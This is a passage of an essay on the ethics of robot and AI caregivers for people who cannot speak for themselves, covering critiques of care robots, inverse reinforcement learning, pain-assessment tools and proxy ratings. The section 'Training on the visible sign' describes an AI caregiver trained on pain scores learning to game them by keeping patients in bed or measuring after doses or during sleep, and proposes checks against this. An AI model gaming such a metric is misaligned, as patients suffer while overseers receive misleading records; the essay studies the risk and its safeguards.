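Fixed rules can also be wrong for some people. Some patients would rather put up with pain than be too drowsy to talk to their children, and someone may hate the touch that comforts most people. A rule that forbids the robot to touch a closed mouth with the spoon may leave a few residents hungry because they open their mouths only when they feel the spoon on their lips.

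Whether to keep the rule depends on how serious each kind of mistake is as well as how often it happens. Suppose the rule makes ten residents in 100 wait unnecessarily for a nurse to feed them. Without it, the software would misread five in 100 and give them food they cannot swallow safely. The rule causes twice as many mistakes, but it is still better because choking is much worse than a delayed meal. If no nurse is likely to come, the ten residents may be in as much danger as the five.

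Words like "avoidable" and "unsafe" also leave room for judgment, so applying fixed protections still requires understanding the ward. A nurse who has watched the resident eat should be able to let the robot touch the resident's lips with the spoon. That permission should expire after a few weeks unless someone checks the resident again, because her swallowing may get worse.

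## The view that machines should not be carers for people who cannot refuse them

Some critics would not accept a robot feeding a resident, however safely it did so. The best-known case against robot carers for older people is *In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged care consultant Linda Sparrow. Noel and Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, raised similar worries about children in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010) but were less critical of robot carers for older people in *Granny and the robots* (2012).

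Many of the people these works discuss could complain about a robot or turn it off. A ward can do neither, which strengthens some of the arguments and weakens others.

### Care without recognition

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a windowless nursing home with no human staff. The beds turn the residents, a machine washes them, and screens show them famous gardens. The residents laugh and chat with robot companions, and nobody from outside has come in for five years. Sparrow grants that these residents may be happier than they would be in an ordinary home with overworked and sometimes rude staff, but he still thinks we should avoid this future.

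Sparrow argues that welfare includes some goods that people can lack without noticing. One is *recognition*, which people get when others acknowledge them as individuals and valued members of a community. Another is *respect*, which they get when others give their aims equal weight. An insult denies someone recognition, and an assault denies her respect. He thinks robots can't provide either good, because they have no inner life and don't share human vulnerability. If a housebound woman asks a cleaner to move her chair and the cleaner does, another person has treated her wishes as important. A robot could put the chair in the same place, but she would not get that acknowledgement.

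Sparrow applies this even to people with severe dementia who are unaware of what they lack. Hawkins's principle, that a good must be able to register with the person, conflicts with his view in some cases. Both philosophers can say that a nurse is better for a resident who relaxes when the nurse holds her hand but not when a robot does. But if the resident could never respond differently to the two, only Sparrow would still have a reason to prefer the nurse for her sake.

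Sparrow concedes that some people might choose a machine to bathe them because they find human help embarrassing, or choose one so they can stay at home longer. He calls such free choice the most plausible argument for care robots, though he doubts that people will have good alternatives. The argument does not cover a resident who did not make this choice before she lost capacity, because she cannot make it now.

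### Deception

Sparrow and Sparrow argue that a companion robot can bring lasting comfort only if people take it, consciously or not, for something it isn't. They think people have a weak duty to see the world as it is. Their more serious objection is that most people want friends who really care about them, and falsely believing they have such friends does not satisfy that want. Anyone who sets out to create that belief is manipulating them, even if the aim is to make them happy.

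Parts of this argument do not apply well to wards. Someone who cannot understand what a robot is has no duty to see through it, and an infant does not yet prefer real friends to imaginary ones. The complaint about manipulation is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what designers and staff intend.

The best reply is that comfort need not depend on a false belief. *Granny and the robots* points out that people can enjoy acting as if a machine were alive while knowing that it is not. In one study, researchers showed children how two robots worked, and the children still thought of the robots as possible friends. Some comfort involves no belief about minds, as when a rocking cradle soothes a baby to sleep.

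It can be hard to tell which of these is happening. Sharkey and Sharkey describe an experiment in which preschool children gave similar answers to questions about a robot dog and a stuffed one, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot 39 times. If the answers of children who can talk are a poor guide to how they regard a robot, staff will find it even harder to know how a resident who does not speak regards hers.

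Care staff seem to worry about deception less than philosophers do. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Most interviewees approved of going along with residents who mistook a robot for a real animal, for instance by asking whether the kitten was all right in its basket. One described a woman with very little language left who would say how the cat was feeling but might not answer any other question.

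Another professional thought staff should introduce the robot as a robot, because a resident who thought it was a real animal might become distressed that it never ate or drank. Elsewhere, one resident kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot pet, although she could not walk safely alone, and grew irritated when staff stopped her. Another became so possessive of a robot that she would not let anyone else hold it. Staff treated such attachments as something to manage, and in some homes they gradually withdrew a robot that was disrupting a resident's day.

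These interviews are useful evidence of what happens in nursing homes, but weaker evidence that the deception is harmless. Only seven of the 22 interviewees had used a pet robot with residents, and the original study was about how to introduce the robots. Staff are also not neutral judges, because they benefit when a resident is calmer.

People object more strongly when a machine imitates someone in particular. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025) reports objections from older people, relatives and professional carers to the idea of giving Pepper, a humanoid robot, the voice of a loved one. One older person said, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." Another participant did not want his father to feel that Pepper was his son. Copying a voice exploits the trust a resident has in a real person, unlike using a robot cat, which usually doesn't stand in for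 a particular animal.

Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, proposes "minimally-necessary deception" as part of an ethics for such machines. A furry robot cat would probably meet that standard more easily than a copied voice. But Tamir also cites World Health Organization guidance that nobody should use AI to manipulate people in health care without their valid informed consent. If a lifelike robot counts as manipulation, that guidance would rule it out for people who cannot give such consent, however small the deception.

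### Human contact

For many frail people, the only regular human contact comes from those who wash them, feed them or clean their rooms. Sparrow and Sparrow see little to object to if robots add to this care, but they expect robots to replace staff, because staffing accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes and managers were under pressure to save money. Sparrow adds that governments want care robots largely because they expect a shortage of workers, which robots could ease only by replacing some human labour.

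But if nobody is available to sit with a resident, a robot takes no company away from her. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (2026) quotes Jecker's argument that during a pandemic, robots offer companionship to people who would otherwise have none. Sparrow and Sparrow object to comparing robots with no care at all, since a society could decide to pay for more carers. Which comparison is fair depends on who is deciding, because a government planning for the next decade can raise nursing wages nationally, while a manager with an unfilled shift tonight cannot.

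The danger is that a temporary substitute for human care becomes permanent. One professional in the Irish interviews said that a painting or baking session would be very hard to arrange because "we just haven't enough people", whereas therapy with a robot toy "really does itself". Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, warns that only richer people will be able to choose between human and robot care.

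Defenders also say that machines can free carers to spend more time with residents. Whether they do depends on the task. Suppose staff spend 50 minutes a day with a resident, including 30 at meals. If a robot feeds her and staff spend 20 of the 30 saved minutes with her, her total falls to 40. If a machine instead saves staff 20 minutes of laundry work done out of her sight, and they spend only half of that time with her, her total rises to 60. Automating feeding is therefore a poor way to give her more time with staff, unless someone still sits with her while she eats.

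Nurses seem to make a similar distinction. Tamir cites a review in which nursing staff welcomed robots' help with physically demanding work but had mixed feelings about giving them social tasks. Robots may not save time at all, since James Wright's fieldwork in a Japanese care home found that they failed to save labour.

### Attachment in infancy

A carer's company also affects how an infant develops. *Attachment* is the lasting emotional bond between an infant and her main carer. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot could at best support an insecure bond, because a secure one depends on someone who notices a baby's signals and responds appropriately. A robot may react every time a baby cries without distinguishing hunger from boredom or a foot caught in her blanket. Sharkey and Sharkey cite research in which mothers of insecurely attached babies tended to play with them when the babies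 were tired and feed them when the babies wanted company.

Babies also look to their carers to find out what is safe. In one experiment, researchers put clear plastic over what looked like a sheer drop and had ten-month-olds crawl up to it. The babies crawled on if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked afraid. A robot could make either face, but to choose the right one it would have to work out what the child was about to do and whether that was sensible for her.

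Nobody could ethically raise children with robots to test this, so Sharkey and Sharkey use evidence from severe deprivation. Baby monkeys reared with a cloth-covered dummy clung to it and explored more bravely when it was there, but they grew up with abnormal movements and social behaviour. Monkeys with a swinging dummy developed more normally, and those reared with dogs did better still. Children who stayed in Romanian institutions had much lower intellectual performance than children raised in their original families. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that a robot might be better than nothing in such institutions, but only as a last resort.

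This is a good reason to oppose leaving an infant with a robot all day. It is a much weaker reason to oppose having a robot watch her for an hour, and Sharkey and Sharkey think a couple of hours a day would probably do no more harm than television. Human childcare also varies in quality. In a study they cite, children in home-based day care with an attentive carer had stress hormone levels similar to those of children at home, while children in groups with less attention had higher levels. A fair test would compare the robot with the care a family can get.

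Joanna Bryson, in *Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage* (2010), replied that Sharkey and Sharkey overstate the danger. But she added a worry they had missed: because a robot is more predictable than a parent, some children may come to prefer it and become less attached to their parents.

A safe robot could also make neglect harder to prove. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a British couple who each received a two-year prison sentence for leaving their 16-month-old daughter alone for up to three hours on about three occasions. If a robot had watched her and could have called her parents home within minutes, a prosecutor might have struggled to show that she was in danger, even though she would still have been without her parents.

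### Mistakes that the ward cannot report

Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot that takes doughnuts from a child because its software predicts obesity. Unlike an adult with capacity, a ward cannot argue, complain to the manufacturer or unplug the machine, so the same mistake may continue until somebody else notices.

Human carers make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. Suppose each of six carers has an independent 20% chance of misunderstanding a resident's sign for pain. The chance that all six misunderstand it is 0.2⁶, or about one in 15,600. If one program with the same error rate replaces all six, the chance that the resident is not understood rises to 20%. Real carers learn from one another, so their mistakes are not independent, but replacing several people with one program still removes some chances to catch an error.

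The reply to this view is that human care often fails people who can speak up. *Granny and the robots* quotes a woman who found her husband almost in tears in hospital after he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet on command might have spared him this. A machine also doesn't get irritated when someone with dementia repeats a question.

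Sparrow answers that when people fail to give recognition and respect, others widely see it as a moral failing. That gives relatives grounds to complain, though it did not help the man that morning. A robot's records could make some failures easier to find, if someone reads them. The argument therefore most strongly supports requiring a person who knows the ward to watch the machine and be able to stop it.

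### Carers and tools

Most of these critics accept some machines. Sparrow and Sparrow would allow robots that help staff lift and turn people or carry meal trays, as long as the hours of human care do not fall. Sharkey and Sharkey see no comparable problem with a remote-controlled robot that lets a parent talk to and hug a child in quarantine. Kropf, who defends care robots for early dementia, still thinks current ones are unsuitable for taking over personal hygiene completely.

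On this view, a machine is a tool if a person still decides what the resident needs and remains involved in her care. Software that alerts a nurse that a resident may be in pain is a tool, but a robot that detects pain and gives a sedative by itself is acting as a carer. A feeding robot could be either, depending on whether an aide sits beside the resident and controls the spoon. A robot cat can help a nurse start a conversation with a resident, but it may replace conversation if staff leave it on her lap all afternoon.

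Sparrow and Sparrow warn that monitoring can replace in-person visits to check on someone. If a nurse comes only when an alarm sounds, nobody will come when the software misses a sign of trouble, and the person cannot call for help. Routine visits should therefore continue alongside those prompted by alarms.

*Granny and the robots* rejects a blanket ban. It suggests limiting how long a person may be alone with a robot and requiring the robot to ask permission before moving someone. A ward cannot give that permission, so the rule would need a human carer to be present, or at least a robot that stops when the ward stiffens or pulls away.

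### Evidence that could change the view

Sparrow grants that people in the robot nursing home might be happy, so evidence that robots improve residents' moods would not persuade him. His claim about recognition depends on whether something can be good for a person who could never notice it, which no trial can settle. But Sparrow and Sparrow say that if robots came to have real feelings and relationships, there would presumably be nothing wrong with the robots' companionship.

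Sparrow and Sparrow also propose a *deliberative poll*, in which a representative group of older people would question robotics researchers and their critics at length, then vote on robots and realistic alternatives such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from human carers. They expect the group to reject most uses of robots. A vote in favour would count against their claim that robot care disrespects older people, although people with dementia could take part only in the early stages of the condition.

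The argument about human contact would weaken if residents of ordinary nursing homes still had as much time with people a year or two after the homes introduced robots. Short trials with extra research staff cannot show this. For infants, researchers could follow families who already use robots for part of the day and compare how attached their children are to their parents with how attached similar children in other childcare are to theirs. To test the worry about uncorrected mistakes, they could compare how long it takes someone to notice that a robot has misread a sign of pain or hunger with how long it takes when human staff make the same mistake.

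## Whether a machine can read welfare from behaviour and the body

People can tell that a robot has misread a sign of pain only if they have another way of knowing that the resident is in pain. Developers face the same problem earlier, because they have to decide what a grimace or a refused spoon means before they can train a robot to respond to it. The problem is most serious for those who think care should put the resident's present experience first.

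### What behaviour leaves open

A person's behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, habits, biases and confusion. An observer sees only the result, p(R), and has to work back to R.

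The proof is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. A resident who turns away from every spoon might want to go without food and be acting on that wish perfectly. She might also want nothing in particular and turn her head by reflex, or want to eat but always do the opposite. Even a complete record of her behaviour would fit all three explanations. Whatever a machine did for her, its choice would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

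Scientists often settle such ambiguities by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and found that preferring shorter programs does not help. One of the simplest explanations is that everything she does is exactly what she wants, since it needs little beyond a description of her behaviour. They argue that a realistic account of her wishes, forgetfulness and mistakes would take a longer program. Reversing both the reward (what she wants) and the planner (how she acts on it) adds almost nothing to the length, so a system that preferred short programs could not tell whether she likes custard or hates it and always chooses what she hates.

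People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Nobody can learn these from observation alone, but developers can build them into a machine. A machine may therefore still be able to infer what a ward wants, but only with assumptions that don't come from her behaviour, and the ones that work for healthy adults may be wrong for her. A healthy adult who refuses a meal probably doesn't want it, but the same can't be assumed of the Dutch resident who no longer understood how to eat.

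### A spoon refused eight times in ten

The noisy-choice formula of inverse reinforcement learning, P(action) ∝ exp(βR), makes the problem concrete, with β again standing for the reliability of a person's behaviour. Suppose a resident refuses the spoon eight times in ten. Then

P(refuse) / P(accept) = exp(β × [R(refuse) − R(accept)]) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Taking logarithms gives β times the difference in reward as ln 4, or about 1.39. We can infer this product from the meals, but not β or the difference in reward separately. She may strongly dislike the food and have poor control over her movements, or mildly dislike it and have good control.

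She may also want to eat but be unable to because of her illness. The formula leaves this out, so it needs another term, c, for the effect of things unrelated to her wishes that can make refusal more likely, such as a stiff jaw or a lost skill. Then β × [R(refuse) − R(accept)] + c must equal 1.39.

| Explanation | β | R(refuse) − R(accept) | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike, poor control | 0.5 | 2.77 | 0 | 1.39 |
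| Mild dislike, good control | 5 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.39 |
| A wish to eat, blocked by illness | 1 | −2 | 3.39 | 1.39 |

Watching a thousand more of the same meals would measure the 80% more precisely but would not help show which row is correct. A good carer would act differently in each case, taking the food away if the woman strongly disliked it, trying a different flavour if she mildly disliked it, and helping her eat if she wanted to.

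Changing the meal can reveal β if staff know how much the change is worth to her. Suppose they replace the purée with custard and assume that it is worth exactly one unit more to her, which no number of refusals could establish. She would then refuse about 3% of spoonfuls if she had a mild dislike and good control, 71% if she had a strong dislike and poor control, and 60% if illness was blocking her wish to eat. This still can't separate dislike from illness, because a woman with a β of 1, a moderate dislike of 1.39 and no such illness would also refuse 60% of the custard. To tell these two women apart, someone has to treat the illness and see what happens. Staff did something like this when they gave one Dutch resident medicine to protect her stomach and she began to eat again.

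*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can produce a reward function that works in new environments, even if the function is not exactly right. A care system could compare how a resident eats alone, in a noisy dining room and beside her daughter. This would remove some of the ambiguity about what she wants, but the system would still have to assume how her wishes lead to her actions.

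*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a method that learns from several people who all make mistakes. For each person, it finds every reward function under which their behaviour would fall short of the best by no more than a stated limit. It then keeps the reward functions that fit everyone. One resident could perhaps take the place of several people if the system treated her mornings and evenings as if they came from different people, provided her wishes stayed the same. But someone would have to set the limit for each time of day, and if they set it too low, the method would rule out what she wants.

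### Pain and the people who miss it

Pain is easier to interpret than appetite because almost everyone minds it, and it changes the face and voice in ways that are hard to control. It is safer to assume that something is wrong when a resident winces than to assume any particular reason for her refusing food. Researchers have catalogued the small facial movements that go with pain, such as tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose and parted lips.

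Observational pain scales score such signs. The *Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia* (PAINAD) scale gives zero to two points each for breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. A total of two or more out of ten indicates pain. The *Abbey Pain Scale* gives up to three points for each of six signs, including changes in behaviour and in the body.

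Many nursing homes make little use of these scales. *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia* (Resnick, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) covers 156 residents of seven Maryland homes, all of whom had recent pain or treatment for it on record. Staff found pain in 13% of the residents they questioned, while researchers who watched the residents during an activity found it in 27%. Staff had used the recommended observation checklist for only 14 of the 66 residents with the greatest cognitive impairment. Some residents may have had no pain because their treatment was working, but the staff's questions required residents to remember the previous five days, which is hard to defend for people with severe memory loss.

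Staff may also mistake pain for bad behaviour. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites an Australian study that identified pain in 65.6% of people referred for behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, such as aggression and agitation. An AI caregiver trained to keep residents quiet could make this worse by recommending a sedative for someone who needs a painkiller.

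### How PainChek works

The best-known attempt to automate part of pain assessment is PainChek, a smartphone app from an Australian company of the same name. The user points the camera at the person's face for three seconds, and the software checks for nine facial features associated with pain. The user then answers yes or no to 33 further items about voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body. Each sign present scores one point, for a maximum of 42. The app classes a total of 0–6 as no pain, 7–11 as mild, 12–15 as moderate and 16 or more as severe.

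So a person still provides most of the score. If a resident's face showed all nine features and the user ticked nothing else, the score would indicate mild pain. A robot with only a camera could therefore never rate a resident's pain as moderate, however severe it was.

Nursing homes in Australia, New Zealand and the UK have used the app on a large scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* drew on 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 residents between 2018 and 2023, and linked residents' pain to strain on their carers. The assessors had two hours of training in the app.

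### The hospital study in London

Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the PainChek app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. Two researchers watched each patient at the same time and scored PainChek separately, and one also completed PAINAD. They repeated the assessments after some of the patients had moved, for example from a bed to a chair.

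PainChek and PAINAD scores had a correlation of 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. At rest, PainChek correlated more strongly with the Abbey scale (0.76), but PainChek shares much of that scale's design. Movement seems to make pain easier to detect, either because it hurts or because it brings out pain that was already there.

The categories are less reassuring. At rest, the two PainChek users put patients in the same category 78.3% of the time, which sounds good until one allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

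kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Because 86% of the PainChek ratings at rest were "no pain", two people who assigned categories at random in those proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time. The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.15 at rest, and its confidence interval included zero; after movement it was 0.42. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone falls into one category, and another measure that corrects for this gave 0.76 at rest. Even so, the study included too few patients with clear pain, for whom the app matters most, to show that two users would agree about them.

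PAINAD also indicated pain at rest in 40% of the patients, far more than PainChek did. PAINAD's low threshold may produce false alarms, or PainChek may miss mild pain. Sampson and colleagues could not tell, because they had no reports from the patients themselves. They considered self-report impossible in this group, but 24 of the 62 patients whose dementia they graded had a mild or very mild form. Some of these patients might have been able to answer a simple question.

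PainChek scores also correlated moderately with a scale of physical discomfort that includes breathlessness. Someone who is struggling to breathe may grimace and moan as people in pain do, so a machine that gave a painkiller for every high score would sometimes treat the wrong problem.

### The US trial and the FDA's terms

*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in five US nursing homes, which enrolled 104 residents and included 103 in the main analysis. Two of the paper's five authors work for the company that makes PainChek. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey scale, and neither knew the other's result. Agreement between the two was about 93% for no pain, 69% for mild pain, 75% for moderate pain and 83% for severe pain.

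PainChek acknowledges that its result for mild pain missed the target. The lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 73% but was 62%. For moderate and severe pain, only the best estimate had to reach 73%, which is an easier test. When users repeated an assessment, only 25% of severe ratings were severe again, though few residents had severe pain and it may have changed between assessments. The tool was still more consistent overall than the Abbey scale, with a reliability coefficient of 0.73 against 0.59.

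Mak and colleagues report a predictive value of 75.5% for "no pain", so when PainChek found no pain, the Abbey rater found some about one time in four. For severe pain the value was 38.3%, so the Abbey rater agreed with fewer than four in ten of PainChek's severe ratings. These figures are good enough for a tool that prompts a nurse to look more closely, but not for one that decides alone whether anyone should look.

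The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised the adult version on roughly those terms in October 2025. It is a prescription device for non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Only trained health professionals, including nursing assistants and physical therapists, may use it, and they must interpret the result together with other clinical information. The risks listed by the FDA include falsely low scores, which could leave pain untreated, and falsely high scores, which could lead to inappropriate treatment. The authorisation does not cover hospital patients, infants or robots that give medicine by themselves.

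The trial also excluded people who could not fully show facial expressions, for example because of facial palsy. This was reasonable for a test of facial analysis, but some wards have the same difficulty. Resnick and colleagues warn that wrinkles and Parkinson's disease can be mistaken for signs of pain. A system for people whose faces do not move normally would need to rely on other signs, and developers would have to test it on them.

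### One observer checked against another

Both PainChek studies compared the app with scales that another observer filled in, rather than with the patients' own reports. Agreement with such scales is weaker evidence that the app measures felt pain than it looks. If PAINAD had a correlation of 0.7 with the pain patients felt, PainChek's correlation of 0.79 with PAINAD would be compatible with a correlation between PainChek and felt pain anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. PainChek and PAINAD could agree because they share the same errors, such as counting fear as pain or missing pain in people who keep still.

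Some researchers have found better ways to check pain scales. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (Smrke, Milošič and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of observable signs of pain. The two early studies of PainChek's forerunner used the Abbey scale as the standard, but several studies of other scales asked patients to rate their own pain. One study exposed people with and without Alzheimer's disease to painful stimuli of different strengths. A randomised trial compared agitation in 352 people with dementia before and after treatment for pain.

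Self-report is the best standard, but it is available mainly from people with milder dementia. Using it to interpret behaviour in more advanced dementia means assuming that the same grimace means the same thing a few years later. A trial of treatment avoids this assumption. If a resident groans less and walks further after taking paracetamol, pain was probably part of the problem, although time or attention from staff may also have helped. Nurses can repeat the trial with the same resident, and the result applies to her rather than to an average patient.

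Machines can also measure the body's physiological responses. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN210022)* describes a finger probe that measures pulse, temperature, movement and the skin's electrical conductance, and combines them into an index from 0 to 100. Anaesthetists use it to help decide how much pain medicine to give. The index measures *nociception*, the nervous system's response to potentially harmful events, which can occur in a person under general anaesthetic who feels nothing. So although the probe could be used on someone who cannot move her face, a high reading would not by itself show that she feels pain. A caregiver could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a patient who shows no outward response feels nothing, when some such patients turn out to be aware.

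### Sugar and newborn babies

Research on infants shows how far a visible sign can differ from what it is supposed to measure. Hospitals often give newborns a few drops of sugar solution before pricking the heel for a blood test. In a randomised trial published in *The Lancet* in 2010, researchers in London gave 59 newborns either sucrose or sterile water two minutes before a heel prick. They scored each baby's pain from behaviour and physiology, and used scalp electrodes to record a pattern of brain activity specific to pain.

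The sucrose lowered the average pain score from 8.5 to 5.8. Seven of the 20 babies given sucrose did not change their facial expression, compared with none of the 24 given water. But pain-related brain activity did not differ significantly, averaging 0.10 with sucrose and 0.08 with water, and neither did the reflex that pulls the leg away. The researchers concluded that clinicians should not interpret the lower scores as pain relief.

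Sucrose may still reduce pain. The brain recordings covered only 44 babies, and *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling* (Lord, Harding and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.09 for the difference of 0.02. At the lower end, sucrose would reduce the brain response by more than half. Sucrose might also make the experience less unpleasant without affecting the brain signal the researchers measured. The trial does show that a baby's face can become calm while the best available measure of the brain's response stays about the same.

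Many researchers still treat pain scores as if they were the pain itself. Lord and colleagues' overview of reviews concludes, mainly from lower pain scores, that sucrose effectively reduces pain from blood tests, although it also reports little or no difference in brain activity, heart rate or breathing rate. *The effectiveness of repeated sucrose for procedural pain in neonates* followed 172 premature babies who all received sucrose, and treated their consistently low scores as evidence of how well it worked. With no comparison group, it is hard to tell how low the scores would have been without sucrose.

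Other bodily signs do not reliably settle such disputes. Holding a baby skin to skin also lowers pain scores shortly after a heel prick. In one study that Lord and colleagues describe, babies held for 30 minutes had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva than babies in the control group, but babies held for 80 minutes had more. A system that treated cortisol as the true measure of distress would recommend holding a baby for 30 minutes and warn against holding one for 80.

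### Software for babies' faces and cries

Developers have automated some of this scoring too. In *Assessing procedural pain in infants* (2021), Hoti, Chivers and Hughes tested a PainChek app for babies on videos of vaccinations and compared its scores with those of human observers. Even a version that matched the observers perfectly would have given the babies in the sucrose trial lower pain scores, and there would be the same doubt about what those lower scores meant.

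Cry analysis can use better labels, because the cause of a cry recorded during a vaccination is known. In *Defining and distinguishing infant behavioral states using acoustic cry analysis* (2020), Parga, Anderson and colleagues trained software on cries from vaccinations and ear piercings, and on cries of hunger and fussiness. It identified pain cries with about 91% accuracy and distinguished among pain, hunger and fussiness with about 72% accuracy.

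They then tested the software on the cries of babies with colic, who cry for long periods without an obvious cause. It classed most of these cries as pain. Colic may be painful, but the colic cries were also more intense than the pain cries by several measures, so the software may have learned only to class intense crying as pain. The babies can't confirm whether they are in pain, and a stomach ache may not produce the same cry as a needle.

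For an AI caregiver, what stops a cry is often more important than what caused it. A robot could try feeding a baby, then check for a trapped foot, and call a parent if the crying continued. Each attempt would add evidence that the sound alone does not provide, but it would also delay help for a baby in serious pain. The robot should therefore call a person first if a cry might indicate pain.

### Training on the visible sign

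An unreliable pain score does limited harm while a nurse uses it as one piece of evidence. It becomes more dangerous if developers train a machine to lower it, because the machine would learn whatever lowers the score most easily, whether or not the patient feels better. With babies, the machine might give sugar before every procedure, even avoidable ones.

A reward based only on babies' pain scores would favour opioids over sucrose, despite the possible risk to breathing. According to Lord and colleagues, opioids probably lower pain scores during painful procedures by about 2.6 points compared with placebo. Sucrose probably lowers them by about 1.7 points half a minute after a heel prick. Opioids may also triple the number of episodes in which the baby stops breathing, though the evidence for this is weak.

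With older people, the machine might lower pain scores without using a drug. In the London hospitals, the average PainChek score was 3.6 at rest and 5.3 after movement, so a robot rewarded for low scores could learn to leave patients in bed. Its records would show less pain each week while the patients lost the ability to walk. It could also learn to measure pain just after a dose of medicine, or when patients were asleep.

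Developers can avoid some of this by using the score only to call a nurse and never as a reward. If they use it in training, someone other than the machine should decide when to measure, and the schedule should include times when the resident is moving. It would also help if staff recorded something kept out of training entirely, such as how far a resident walks or how long she stays awake. If her pain score fell while she walked less and slept more, they would have reason to suspect that the machine had learned to suppress the signs of pain. The brain recordings in the sucrose trial provided a similar check.

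### Learning from facial reactions

A pain scale measures only part of welfare. A resident who is enjoying the sun and one who has given up calling for company may both score zero. To learn what someone likes as well as what hurts her, a machine would have to interpret a wider range of reactions.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues tried this with healthy adults in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). A camera recorded participants' faces as they watched a game in which a computer-controlled taxi could pick up passengers or crash. Their payment depended on how well the taxi did. Because the researchers had set the points for each event, they could train a neural network to link facial reactions to good and bad outcomes. The network could then use recorded reactions to rank events in the game by how good they were, and live reactions to improve the taxi's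 driving. It also worked to some extent when people watched a robot arm sort objects.

The method is attractive for wards because participants didn't have to press a button or give a rating. A ward's case is simpler in one respect, since she would be reacting to her own lunch rather than to points in a game. But the participants understood the game and wanted the taxi to succeed, and the researchers knew the correct values to train on. Nobody has those values for a resident with advanced dementia. A network trained on healthy adults might also misread her, because illness can change how a face moves.

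Developers could start with events they are fairly sure she likes or dislikes, such as a song she has loved for sixty years or a blood test. The system could record how she reacts to a few dozen such events, then check whether it can tell from her reactions which new ones she likes. Staff would have to repeat the check as her illness progressed, because the system might otherwise mistake a slower or stiffer face for indifference. For many of these events, including the song, the system would rely on a relative's or nurse's judgment of whether she enjoyed them.

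## How well families and staff judge the life of someone who cannot answer

A daughter may tell a robot that her mother enjoyed a song, but a mother with advanced dementia cannot confirm it. People with milder dementia can still rate their own lives, so researchers ask them and a relative or nurse the same questions, then compare the answers to test how well others judge those lives.

### Ratings of life with dementia

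The questionnaire researchers use most, Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD), covers 13 subjects such as mood, memory, friends and money. Each gets one to four points, so totals run from 13 to 52. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)* (Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,330 pairs of ratings from eight European countries. Relatives rated people who lived at home, and staff rated people in nursing homes.

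| | Person's own rating | Proxy's rating | Average gap | Range of about 95% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, rated by a relative | 33.5 | 28.8 | −4.7 | −16.2 to +6.7 |
| In a nursing home, rated by staff | 32.5 | 31.5 | −1.0 | −13.4 to +11.4 |

Römhild and colleagues treated a gap of up to three points between a resident's own rating and someone else's as acceptable. Staff ratings met that standard on average, but they were often much too high for one resident and much too low for the next. If the gaps follow a bell curve, only about 36% of staff ratings fall within three points of the resident's own. Relatives' ratings were too low on average. A system could correct for this by adding 4.7 points to each, but only about 39% would then fall within three points. Researchers can tolerate that much scatter when they compare two large groups of patients, but it matters a great deal when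 an AI caregiver is looking after one person.

It is unclear whether staff judge better than families. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) pooled four studies in which both groups rated care-home residents, and found no overall difference. But *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) found that home-care nurses' ratings followed people's own reports more closely than relatives' ratings did.

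The wording of the question also affects how closely a proxy's rating matches the person's own. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies. When proxies gave their own opinion, they rated the person's life about half a standard deviation lower than the person did. When they answered as they thought the person would, the gap was about half as large. In one of the studies, people with Alzheimer's disease rated their lives at 34.7 on the QoL-AD. Their carers gave 29.5 as their own opinion and 32.1 when they tried to answer for the patient. To learn what a resident thought of lunch, a system should therefore ask her daughter, "What would she say about lunch?" It can also ask for the daughter's own opinion, but it should store the two answers separately.

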